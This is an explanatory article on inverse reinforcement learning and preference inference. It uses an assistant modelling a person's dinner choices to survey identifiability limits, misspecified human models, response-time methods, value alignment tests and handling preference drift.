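Occam's razor, the usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well, favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. A typical simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in that program, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable.

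This prior does not exclude the degenerate pairs, because they are themselves very simple:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair that is compatible with Maya's behaviour.
2. Add an instruction that applies the planner to the reward function. The result is her policy.
3. Add instructions that turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, these are "give 1 if the action matches the policy, otherwise 0" and "take the action with the highest reward".

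The final program is only a few instructions longer than the shortest one possible, so the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest.

A pair that matches human judgement is probably longer, because it has to specify how far each choice departs from what the person wanted. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes these biased offers, but not the offers people would have made without the bias. Judgements about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and people sometimes change their own when someone argues with them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a reasonable pair contains information that the policy lacks, but they offer this as a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable".

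Other measures of simplicity have similar gaps. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs, which can run about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the reward function's complexity still allows the pair with zero reward, and limiting the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a degenerate pair could still satisfy this rule if its planner were indifferent in some situations and greedy in the others.

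### What depends on the programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Between any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the program for the true pair is just "0" and every other program is extremely long. The true pair would then be the simplest, but only someone who already knew it could design such a language.

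The claims about simplicity therefore cover only "reasonable" languages, in which a short program can apply a planner to a reward function, negate both, or find the action with the highest reward. The theorem that any reward function fits any policy doesn't depend on the language.

Every compatible pair makes the same predictions, so the data never outweigh the choice of language. In most uses of Occam's razor, that choice matters less as data accumulate, because wrong explanations make wrong predictions. The choice is especially important when comparing the sensible pair with its mirror image. If the mirror image needs 10 extra bits for the negation, the prior favours the sensible pair by about 1,000 to 1. But a language with a built-in instruction for finding the worst option, and none for the best, could favour the mirror image just as strongly.

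### How beliefs and utilities trade off

Even if the assistant knows that a person is rational, it may not be able to tell what they want. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but her opponent, Bob, is playing very confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think her hand is better, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he will, judging by his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but each leads to the same call when combined with a different belief.

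The same problem arises in a milder form whenever someone chooses under uncertainty. Suppose either the regular cook or a stand-in is working at the noodle shop tonight. Maya may think the two are equally likely and value a bowl at 10 whoever makes it. Or she may think there is only a 25% chance that the regular cook is working, but value his noodles at 20 and the stand-in's at 6.67.

| | Regular cook | Stand-in | Expected utility of a bowl |
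|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances, equal utilities | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 10 |
| Unequal chances, unequal utilities | 0.25 × 20 = 5 | 0.75 × 6.67 = 5 | 10 |

Only the products affect her choices. If the assistant offers her one voucher valid when the regular cook is working and another valid when the stand-in is, she is indifferent between them in both cases.

Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, gives the general rule. If μ is the probability that a person really gives to a state of the world and u is their utility function in that state, then any other probability μ̃ explains the same choices, as long as the utilities in that state change to

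ũ = (μ / μ̃) × u

An observer who knew how Maya would choose between every pair of bets still could not separate her beliefs from her utilities. The usual solution is to assume that utility is state-independent, which here means that a bowl is worth the same to her whoever cooks it. Her indifference between the vouchers then implies that she thinks the cooks are equally likely to be there.

State-independence, the assumption that a payment is worth the same to someone whichever event occurs, is doubtful whenever people care about the event itself. Democrats and Republicans give very different estimates of each party's chances, even when researchers pay for accuracy. They may have different beliefs, or they may be exaggerating because they have a stake in the result. Tsakas notes that economists who pay people to report their beliefs often make this assumption without discussing it.

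The test in which the assistant tells Maya that the shop is open still works despite the trade-off. If she has tired of noodles, she will prefer going home even when she knows she could have a bowl, and multiplying her utilities by a positive number can't reverse that preference. But we still can't tell from her behaviour whether she neglects a possibility because she thinks it is unlikely or because she cares little about what happens if it comes true.

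Even if an observer knows a person's utility function, they can't fully infer that person's beliefs from behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work, and ask which it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of cause and effect fit everything the AI has seen. In one, the first treatment has an average utility of 0.2 for these patients and the second 0.8. In the other, the figures are 0.8 and 0.4. An observer who knows the AI's goal and that it chooses optimally still can't tell which treatment it would pick. Sometimes an observer can rule out a choice, and this is easier if the new condition was common in the original data.

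### What a correct planner leaves open

Suppose the assistant knows both Maya's planner and her beliefs. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour, usually assumes something similar. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the two kinds of change to a reward function that do not affect a Boltzmann planner's policy.

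One is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for reaching a place and subtracts it again when the person leaves:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ gives each situation a bonus, and γ is the discount on later rewards. If Maya gains 3 points on reaching the corner and loses 3 on leaving it, the two cancel out without discounting, so her route stays the same.

The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose the kitchen is fast on half the evenings and slow on the rest, and Maya can't tell which until she has ordered. Her reward could be 4 for a fast meal and 2 for a slow one, or 8 and −2. The average is 3 either way, so her behaviour is the same.

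Neither change affects how a reward function ranks policies in the same environment, but the second can matter when the environment changes. If the shop loses a cook and every meal becomes slow, going home is worth 0 and stopping is worth either 2 or −2, but her past visits don't show which.

An assistant can sometimes choose well without resolving such an ambiguity. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping every reward function that fits and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss. If the kitchen becomes faster, the assistant can safely recommend noodles, because noodles score higher under both reward functions. If it becomes slower, either recommendation could be worse for Maya by 2. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that even the smallest worst-case loss may be too large, in which case the assistant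 needs more evidence or must accept a weaker guarantee. Their method also needs a link between preferences and behaviour. Without one, every reward function fits, and the worst-case loss is again at least half of the largest possible regret.

Mistakes can make behaviour more informative. If Maya always chose the better option, her visits would show that she prefers noodles to going home, but not by how much. Under the Boltzmann rule, the assistant can infer the strength of her preference from how often she doesn't stop. *Human irrationality* proves that in some cases perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while Boltzmann behaviour identifies it completely. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers agents that are still learning to act well. An observer who knows only that such an agent's average regret shrinks towards zero can, in general,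 infer only the agent's preferred action in each situation. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann rule can estimate the whole reward function. Any estimate of how strongly Maya prefers noodles therefore depends on the assistant's assumptions about her errors.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No planner researchers can write down matches a person exactly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors are harmless. Suppose the assistant assumes planner f, but Maya really uses planner g with reward function R₂. With enough data, the assistant finds a reward function R₁ for which f(R₁) = g(R₂). f is robust to the error if R₁ is always equivalent to R₂ for the purpose at hand, for example if both give the same ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate prove that this requires g to produce, from every reward function, the same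 behaviour that f would produce from an equivalent one.

A wrong value of β passes this test because it only rescales the inferred utilities and leaves the ranking of Maya's options unchanged, but a systematic bias can fail it. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) note in *Supervised Reward Inference* that the Boltzmann rule is only sure to recover the optimal policies if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Someone who gives in to doughnuts on most evenings does not meet that condition.

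Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of the error and conclude that even a slight mistake in the assumed planner can badly distort the inferred rewards. For example, with β = 1, a utility gap of 0.02 in favour of noodles gives a stopping rate of 50.5%, and the same gap in favour of home gives 49.5%. An error of one percentage point in the assumed planner can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The reversal does Maya little harm if she really is almost indifferent, but much more if she cares a great deal and plans so badly that she stops only half the time.

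*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, is more optimistic. To obtain its worst case, it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen naturally. Under a further assumption, it proves an upper limit on the average error:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π\* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the average squared distance between the inferred reward parameters, θ̃, and the true ones, θ\*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assumed policy π̃ is from the true policy π\*, averaged over the situations the person visits. Halving the error in the model of behaviour halves the limit.

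The further assumption, strong log-concavity, roughly means that raising the reward for an option never makes a person less likely to choose it. If Maya prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better won't make her more likely to choose vanilla. The constant c measures how strongly the assumption holds, and when c is small, the limit is too loose to be useful. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan found a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption, though many of the biases they simulated satisfied it.

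Skalse and Abate object that the paper doesn't establish how often log-concavity holds, and that it assumes a single reward function fits best, which is usually false. They also reject its measure of distance between reward functions. If noodles are worth 0.01 in one function and −0.01 in another, the two are close but lead to opposite actions, whereas values of 1 and 1,000 are far apart but lead to the same action. The limit is therefore a good reason to keep improving models of behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that an assistant with a small error will recommend the right thing.

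### Preferences that change over time

A tracker faces a further ambiguity because it allows preferences to change. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, assume a planner closely related to the Boltzmann rule and give a formula for every time-varying reward function that fits a policy:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

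Here π_t(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s at time t, and s′ is the next situation. The observer can choose any value for ν in each situation at each step before the end, so 20 situations and 365 steps give 7,300 free numbers.

Even if Maya behaves the same way at every step, a reward function that changes at every step can explain her behaviour. Her behaviour can also change when her preferences do not. For example, she may stop making detours to collect stamps on the noodle shop's loyalty card because she is about to move away and won't have time to use them.

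Shehab and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by looking for the explanation with the fewest changes in the reward function. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards for as long as one constant reward function can explain the behaviour. When that becomes impossible, it records a change and starts a new interval. They prove that the algorithm finds the smallest possible number of changes and runs in reasonable computing time.

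The assumption suits preferences that stay the same for long periods and then jump, as the commuters' travel styles did when Santiago redesigned its public transport. It suits gradual drift less well, because the algorithm would have to represent a slow loss of interest as a series of jumps. Preferring a simple explanation is useful here because Shehab and colleagues have already fixed the planner. Otherwise, an indifferent planner and a reward of zero would explain the whole year without any changes.

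### Assumptions that people share

People regularly interpret one another's behaviour and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong notes that almost everyone agrees that someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, and that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. The people being described usually agree too. He suggests that this is because people have similar mental machinery and use it to understand both themselves and others. He turns this agreement into the normative assumption that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality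 is evidence about what these really are.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed more explicit principles in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Under his principle of charity, the interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has led. Under his rationalisation principle, those beliefs and desires should give Karl good reasons for what he does. In Maya's case, the rationalisation principle counts against the indifferent and anti-greedy planners, and charity counts against the idea that she wants to arrive without cash.

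These replies accept the theorem, because they add assumptions that behaviour can't establish. Armstrong concedes that agreement varies between cultures and individuals, and even within one person. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since people tend to overestimate how rational others are. An assistant that adopts the shared assumptions will probably understand Maya about as well as a sensible neighbour would and make some of the same mistakes.

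### Using a rough or learned model of the planner

An assistant may not need to know the planner exactly. In simulations in *Human irrationality*, a learner that knew the type of a person's bias but had the wrong value for its strength often inferred rewards much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann rule. When the simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, it even helped to assume that the person heavily discounted later rewards, which is a different kind of short-sightedness. But assuming the Boltzmann rule for a biased person could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

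The learner still needs information beyond behaviour to determine the type of bias. The researchers used simulated people partly because nobody can observe a real person's reward function directly. If they had inferred that reward function using a wrong theory of bias, they could not have noticed the mistake.

Another approach is to learn the link between behaviour and preferences from examples. Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network to infer reward functions from behaviour, using many tasks for which they know both. In one test, a simulated robot arm reached towards where an object should go but didn't pick anything up. A second robot, trained on the inferred rewards, covered an average of 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Standard methods for imitating behaviour made no progress.

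The method also worked when the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as each wrong place corresponded to a single goal. So it can learn that someone who always reaches in the opposite direction wants what is behind them. It learns this from the right answers included in the training examples, since behaviour alone could never show it.

Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs examples with known rewards, and that the people it later observes must behave like those in the examples. Their main experiments used up to 1,280 simulated tasks, each with 10,000 labelled situations. An assistant could give Maya practice tasks with known goals, but it would have to assume that she adopts those goals and pursues them as she does her own. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that better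 models, whether written by hand or learned from data, will never be completely free of error.

### Doing without the separation

The researcher Abram Demski argues in *Policy Alignment* that an assistant need not separate beliefs from utilities at all. A typical value-learning system tries to learn a person's utility function and then maximises it using its own beliefs. Demski proposes that it should instead choose the action that the person would most want it to take, judged by the person's own beliefs and utilities together:

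choose the action a that maximises Σ P(s | a) × U(s), summed over all possible states of the world s

Here P and U both belong to the person, and P takes into account what the person would expect if the assistant chose a after seeing its evidence. The formula depends only on the products of probability and utility, so both accounts of the noodle shop's cooks lead to the same recommendation.

The two approaches differ when people and the AI system disagree about the facts. Suppose the system is confident that a plan will do great good, people are confident that it will do great harm, and there is no time to find out who is right. A value-learning system carries out the plan, but Demski's does not.

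One commenter objected that an AI system that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner would rather it didn't. Demski replied that the owner would want it to buy the ticket if they trusted its judgement about lotteries, and would have good reason to object if they didn't. By the same reasoning, if Maya thinks the noodle shop is closed but trusts the assistant to check the opening hours, she would want it to tell her the shop is open.

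Demski sets irrationality aside in his argument and concedes that this leaves part of the problem unsolved. People's beliefs are often inconsistent, so the assistant would still have to decide which of Maya's judgements are mistakes and which express what she really thinks. This decision is another choice between planners, and her behaviour is compatible with all of them.

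## Experiments and questions that separate the explanations

An assistant cannot identify Maya's planner from her behaviour alone. If it assumes one, it can add to what it learns from her walks home by seeing what she does when her situation changes, measuring her beliefs separately, timing her answers, or giving her a short test. Each kind of evidence removes a particular ambiguity and needs its own assumption.

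### Changing the situation

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the ambiguities that experiments can remove from those they can't. Someone who values everything equally may behave in any way, so no experiment can rule out indifference. Nor can an experiment detect whether someone has doubled all her utilities or added 5 to each. But many reward functions fit only because the observer has seen the agent in too few situations, and experiments can rule those out.

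In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. This could be because only x is rewarding, or because square y is rewarding too, but less than x. The experimenter moves the walls and finds that the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. So y has some value, and the distances show roughly how it compares with x. Similarly, if roadworks doubled Maya's walk to the noodle shop, the assistant could learn from her choices how she values noodles compared with the curry house next to her office.

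An experimenter who can create any situation needs surprisingly few experiments. Applied to Maya's dinners, Amin and Singh's procedure works like this:

1. Offer her choices between pairs of dinners until it is clear which she likes best and which least. Suppose these are noodles, which get a utility of 1, and no dinner at all, which gets 0.
2. Offer her a choice between curry for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of noodles and a 50% chance of no dinner.
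3. If she takes the curry, its utility is at least 0.5, so raise the chance of noodles to 75%. If she takes the gamble, lower it to 25%.
4. Keep halving the range. After seven choices it is less than 0.01 wide.

In the proof, each experiment collects a choice about every outcome at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of outcomes and the required precision.

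Nobody can rearrange Maya's life this freely. When only some situations are available, Amin and Singh suggest choosing the one that is sure to rule out the most reward functions, then repeating. They tested this on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

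### Two agents with the same reward function

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two situations can be enough under the planner that Shehab and colleagues assume. For a reward function that stays constant, the formula for everything that fits one agent's policy becomes

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here λ sets how noisy the choices are, and v(s) is the total value the agent expects from situation s onwards. The observer is again free to choose v(s), because an action's appeal combines its immediate reward with the value of what follows, and the observer can learn only the combination from the policy.

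We can test whether Maya's 3-point bonus for reaching the corner is real by observing a second agent with the same reward function but a different discount rate. Maya lost the 3 points again when she left the corner, and the gain and loss cancelled out only because she didn't discount. If the second agent counts the next step's rewards at half their value, she would gain 3 points and lose only 1.5, so she should go by the corner more often than Maya if the bonus is real.

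Changing what actions lead to can also separate the explanations. In an earlier example, Maya's visits fitted a reward of either 2 or −2 for a slow meal, because she never knew in advance whether the kitchen would be slow. Her choice on one evening when she does know would show which value is right.

Both agents have the same r, so the observer can eliminate r by setting their two formulas equal. With 20 situations and 3 actions, this gives 60 equations for 40 unknown values, 20 for each agent. If the agents' circumstances differ enough, the equations have at most one solution, apart from an added constant that never affects behaviour. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a condition for this that a computer can check. The matrix of coefficients must have rank 39, one less than the number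 of unknowns. They warn that small errors in the estimated probabilities can change the rank, so two nearly identical situations are a poor basis for the calculation.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of agents is enough if part of the situation changes independently of everything else, as the weather does. Maya can't affect the rain, so any pleasure or misery she gets from rain itself is the same whatever she does, and her choices never show it. This doesn't matter while the assistant only suggests dinners, but it would if it began to choose her holidays.

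### Why the reward function must stay fixed

The "two agents" could be Maya on ordinary evenings and Maya during the roadworks, but only if her tastes are the same in both periods. If they differ, r no longer disappears from the equations, and an observer can learn nothing from her behaviour during the roadworks about what she wanted before. A reward function that may vary over time stays ambiguous, but Cao and colleagues show that an observer can often recover a constant one from a single agent with a deadline. The agent's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches while its rewards stay the same, so each step provides new evidence.

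Amin and Singh also need a fixed reward function, because they keep only the functions that fit every experiment so far. Suppose curry is worth 0.7 to Maya when the search begins. She prefers it to a 50% chance of noodles, so the assistant discards every value below 0.5. That night she gets food poisoning from a curry, and curry's value to her drops to 0.3. She now takes every gamble the assistant offers, and the search ends at about 0.5, a value curry never had for her. One careless choice at the start would have the same effect.

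As a check, the assistant can ask the 50% question again at the end. The equations for two agents allow a similar check because they outnumber the unknowns. If no reward function fits both periods, either Maya's preferences changed between them or the assistant has the wrong planner. With real data, the assistant must also allow for sampling error, since equations estimated from a few weeks of walks will never agree exactly.

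### Measuring beliefs through a proxy

These experiments assume that the observer knows what the agent believes. When the agent's utilities depend on the event she is betting on, the observer cannot separate her beliefs from her utilities using her bets alone. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) describes a way to measure the beliefs separately.

In his example, a neurological illness has left a man paralysed, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, the same indifference implies that she thinks he has a 10% chance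 of recovery.

Now suppose the man enters a trial of a new drug. His wife knows he is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo, but she doesn't know which he gets. Tsakas asks her how likely he is to have received the drug if he recovers, and if he doesn't. She answers 0.80 and 0.40. An experimenter can use bets to reward honest answers here, because once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she has no reason to care which pill he took.

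Her answers must average out to the known 50% chance of getting the drug. If p is her probability that he recovers during the trial,

0.80p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.50, so p = 0.25

The probability that he got the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Half of all patients get the placebo, so her probability of recovery given the placebo is 0.05/0.50, or 10%. A placebo doesn't change his chances, so she also put his chance of recovery at 10% before the trial. Her choice about the insurance then shows that she really does value a dollar 81 times as much if he recovers.

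Tsakas calls the trial a proxy, and it replaces one assumption with several milder ones. The wife must not care about the treatment once she knows the result, which rules out a drug with nasty side effects. She must accept the 50% figure and believe the placebo does nothing. Choices can sometimes contradict these assumptions but never confirm them. She must also think the drug affects recovery, and her answers can show whether she does. The result can be sensitive to those answers. If she had said 0.70 instead of 0.80, the result would have been 20% instead of 10%.

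A drug trial is hard to arrange, but Tsakas points out in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) that evidence of uncertain reliability also works. Suppose the assistant wants to know whether Maya thinks the regular cook has a 50% or a 25% chance of working tonight. It finds a staff rota that lists him for tonight, and tells her there is an even chance that the rota is current, and therefore right, or out of date and uninformative. It then asks her how likely the rota is to be current if he turns out to be there. Her answer should be 67% if she originally gave him a 50% chance, and 80% if she gave him 25%. People often reason badly about conditional probabilities, so Tsakas suggests using further data to correct for how they depart from Bayes' rule.

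This method matters when the assistant uses Maya's belief for something other than predicting her bets, such as deciding whether to tell her who is cooking. Predicting her bets doesn't require the method, because every matching pair of beliefs and utilities predicts them equally well.

### Timing the answers

Even if the assistant knows Maya's beliefs, her choices reveal only the product of β and the gap in value between her options. Her response times can separate the two. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites studies in which people infer the strength of others' preferences from response times, even while bargaining.

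The usual model is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. As a person compares two options, evidence accumulates in a running total:

W(τ) = v × τ + B(τ)

The drift v is the gap in value between the options, τ is the time so far, and B(τ) is random noise. The person chooses one option when W reaches b and the other when it reaches −b. When the gap is large, W usually reaches a boundary quickly. A cautious person has a high b, so she takes longer and makes fewer mistakes.

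Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, note that the choices alone follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 2b. A gap of v = 2.2 with b = 0.5 and a gap of v = 1.1 with b = 1 therefore both give a 90% choice rate. But the average response time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), which is 0.18 of the model's time units in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The choice rate gives bv, and the average time then gives b/v, so together they determine b and v. This works only if the noise is equally strong each time. If tiredness makes Maya's thinking noisier, the assistant will misjudge the gap.

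Response times also help when preferences vary. Suppose that on two evenings in three Maya prefers noodles to going home by a gap of 1.5, and on the third she prefers going home by a gap of 4. With β = 1 she chooses noodles 55% of the time, although on average she gains more from going home. Echenique and colleagues study the same problem for a group of anonymous people who each answer once. They prove that response times make it possible to recover the average gap if everyone has the same b, but choices alone do not.

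### Are yes-or-no answers enough?

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) considers a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, trained on many people's choices. The transformer then receives examples of a new person's choices and must predict her other choices without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei prove that if the examples don't include response times, its predictions in some cases remain wrong however many examples it receives.

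The proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer, which averages the new person's answers and applies a fixed linear formula to estimate her utilities. The average rises less and less steeply as her preferences grow stronger, so no linear formula can be right for everyone. Dividing her average answer by her average response time gives a quantity proportional to the gap in value, so the linear formula then works.

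The theorem shows that one kind of shortcut fails and that response times repair it. This is narrower than the fundamental limit of binary answers that Sun and colleagues describe. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that under the same model of choice, learning from binary answers is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. With enough varied questions, an assistant that fits a new regression to Maya's answers can recover her utilities on the scale set by β.

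The shortcut matters in practice because refitting a large model for each user takes a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a full transformer, on simulated people. Without response times, its accuracy was 92.5% for people like those in its training data and 69.4% for people unlike them. With response times, its accuracy was 90.5% and 87.5%, respectively. The gain was smaller on 42 participants' real food choices. When the model was given 16 examples from people it had not trained on, response times raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%.

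Response times are easy to collect because most software already records when people answer. But they include time spent reading the question and tapping the screen. If Maya decides in one second and spends another half-second reading and tapping, the assistant will underestimate the gap by a third unless it subtracts the extra time. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) adds that the basic model can't account for changes in speed or caution as people learn. If Maya answers faster in June than in May, a tracker using that model could conclude that she likes noodles more, when she may just know the app better.

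### A short test of agreement

Often the assistant only needs to check whether the utilities it has learned for Maya are still good enough, which is easier than learning them again. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, study this problem for a human testing whether a robot's values match their own well enough. They prove that two questions are enough to check a rational robot, however many outcomes there are, if each question can ask for a complete policy.

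They also suggest that a robot might test a human. The assistant can use this reversed version to check its own model, by setting the questions from the model's utilities and letting Maya's answers decide whether the model passes. Suppose it allows an error of 0.1 in each utility, on a scale where noodles are worth 1 and no dinner is worth 0:

| Dinner | Utility in the model | Chance of noodles in the low gamble | Chance of noodles in the high gamble |
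|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 0.7 | 60% | 80% |
| Home cooking | 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| Sandwich | 0.2 | 10% | 30% |

The first question is whether Maya would rather have each dinner for certain than take its low gamble, which leaves her with no dinner if she loses. The second is whether she would rather take each dinner's high gamble than have that dinner for certain. If she prefers curry to its low gamble, curry's utility is at least 0.6, and if she prefers the high gamble to curry, curry's utility is at most 0.8. The model passes if she answers yes to both questions for all three dinners, which makes six choices in total.

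A pass also shows that the model is right about which dinners are best and worst, since nobody who liked curry more than noodles would swap curry for an 80% chance of noodles. The one exception is someone indifferent to everything, who could give any answers.

Brown and colleagues prove that if the largest error in any utility is at most ε(1 − γ)/2, acting on one set of utilities loses at most ε as measured by the other. The result holds in both directions, so it also limits how much Maya loses when the assistant acts on its model. For a single dinner, γ is 0, and she loses at most 0.2 if the largest error is 0.1. If γ is 0.9, so that later dinners count nearly as much as tonight's, she can lose up to 2 in total from the same error.

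If Maya tires of noodles and their value drops from 1 to 0.6, she will refuse all three high gambles. If she instead comes to like curry more and its value rises to 0.9, she will refuse only the high gamble for curry. The pattern of failures therefore suggests which utility to repair. Because she is told the chances, her beliefs about the shop's opening hours don't affect her answers, as long as she trusts the assistant to deliver what it offers.

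### How the test fares with real people

The proof assumes that the person taking the test always chooses the better option, and Maya does not. Suppose the model is exactly right, β is 1, and the full gap between noodles and no dinner is 5.2. The two options in each question then differ by only 0.52, so she gives the expected answer to any one question 63% of the time, and to all six only 6% of the time. The assistant would therefore reject a perfect model on 94% of its tests. It can ask each question several times, allow larger errors, or treat the answers as evidence in Bayes' rule instead of requiring a perfect score. Many people also give extra weight to certainty, which would bias their answers to this kind of question.

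Brown and colleagues' more practical test uses only comparisons in which the expected difference is large. In a driving simulation, they collected 100 preferences between routes from a simulated person and removed the redundant ones. One resulting test had only six questions and correctly classified every reward function they tried. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

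Watching Maya's evenings cannot replace the questions. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can certify an agent whose planner is unknown, because even an agent that acts at random might do the right thing every time. Questions are limited too, because they can cover only outcomes that the model represents. If Maya goes to the shop to see a friend who works there, the model could pass a test about dinners and still fail on the friend's day off.

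### When to repeat the test

A pass shows that the model was right when Maya answered. How long the assistant can rely on that result depends on how fast her preferences drift. If she has a 2% chance each day of tiring of noodles, the chance that she still likes them falls to 90% after five days and to 50% after about 34. To stay at least 90% sure, the assistant would have to test her every five days, which would annoy her and might change the preferences it was measuring.

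The assistant can save the test for when an error is likely or would be serious. It can observe her ordinary choices without bothering her, so it can use a CUSUM alarm on those choices to decide when to ask. Twenty days after a pass, there is a one-in-three chance that she has tired of noodles. That risk is tolerable for a dinner suggestion she can ignore, but not for a non-refundable ramen tour of Japan. Before booking the tour, the assistant should ask again, but only the questions whose answers could change the booking.

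If the model fails, the assistant should repeat the failed questions before it changes anything, in case Maya answered carelessly. If the model fails them again but had passed an earlier test, this suggests that her preferences changed between the two tests. Her choices from before the earlier test then describe her old tastes, and her choices from between the tests may describe her old tastes or her new ones.

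## Revising the model as preferences move

Once the assistant concludes that Maya's preferences have changed, it has to decide how to use the evidence from before the change. Her old choices are partly misleading, but they are most of the evidence it has about her. It can gradually give old evidence less weight, keep only evidence from a recent window, start again from the point where it detected a change, or store several versions of her preferences and switch between them.

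### How much weight to give old evenings

In gradual forgetting, each older evening counts γ times as much as the next, where γ is between 0 and 1. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount on later rewards.) The assistant's estimate of Maya's stopping rate is then a weighted average, which it can update each night without storing the past:

new estimate = γ × old estimate + (1 − γ) × x

Here x is 1 if she stopped tonight and 0 if she didn't. With γ = 0.9, an evening a month ago has about 4% of tonight's weight.

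If Maya's rate falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the expected estimate after n more evenings is 0.3 + 0.6γⁿ, which comes within 0.1 of the new rate when γⁿ drops below 1/6. That takes 18 evenings at γ = 0.9 and 179 at γ = 0.99. The slower setting is steadier. Before the change, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)), or about 0.07 at γ = 0.9 and 0.02 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, the assistant will often estimate her rate at 0.83 or 0.97 when it is still 0.9.

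A window counts the last w evenings equally and ignores the rest. It involves the same trade-off between lag and noise:

| Rule | Evenings until the expected estimate is within 0.1 of the new rate | Standard deviation before the change |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 18 | 0.07 |
| Window of 19 evenings | 16 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 | 179 | 0.02 |
| Window of 199 evenings | 166 | 0.02 |

Gradual forgetting responds faster at first. Five evenings after the change, the expected estimate is 0.65 with gradual forgetting at γ = 0.9 and 0.74 with the 19-evening window. But after 19 evenings the window contains no evidence from before the change, while gradual forgetting still has an expected error of 0.08.

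The assistant can avoid most of this trade-off by restarting its estimate when an alarm goes off. The CUSUM detector raises an alarm about five evenings after the fall to 0.3, on average, and until then the assistant can average over years of evenings. But the new estimate starts from very little evidence, and that evidence is unrepresentative because a run of misses set off the alarm. If Maya missed three evenings in a row, an estimate from those evenings alone is 0. Adding one imaginary stop and one imaginary miss gives a more sensible 0.2. After a false alarm, the assistant also discards good evidence. Resetting suits sudden changes better than gradual ones, which have no single date at which to reset.

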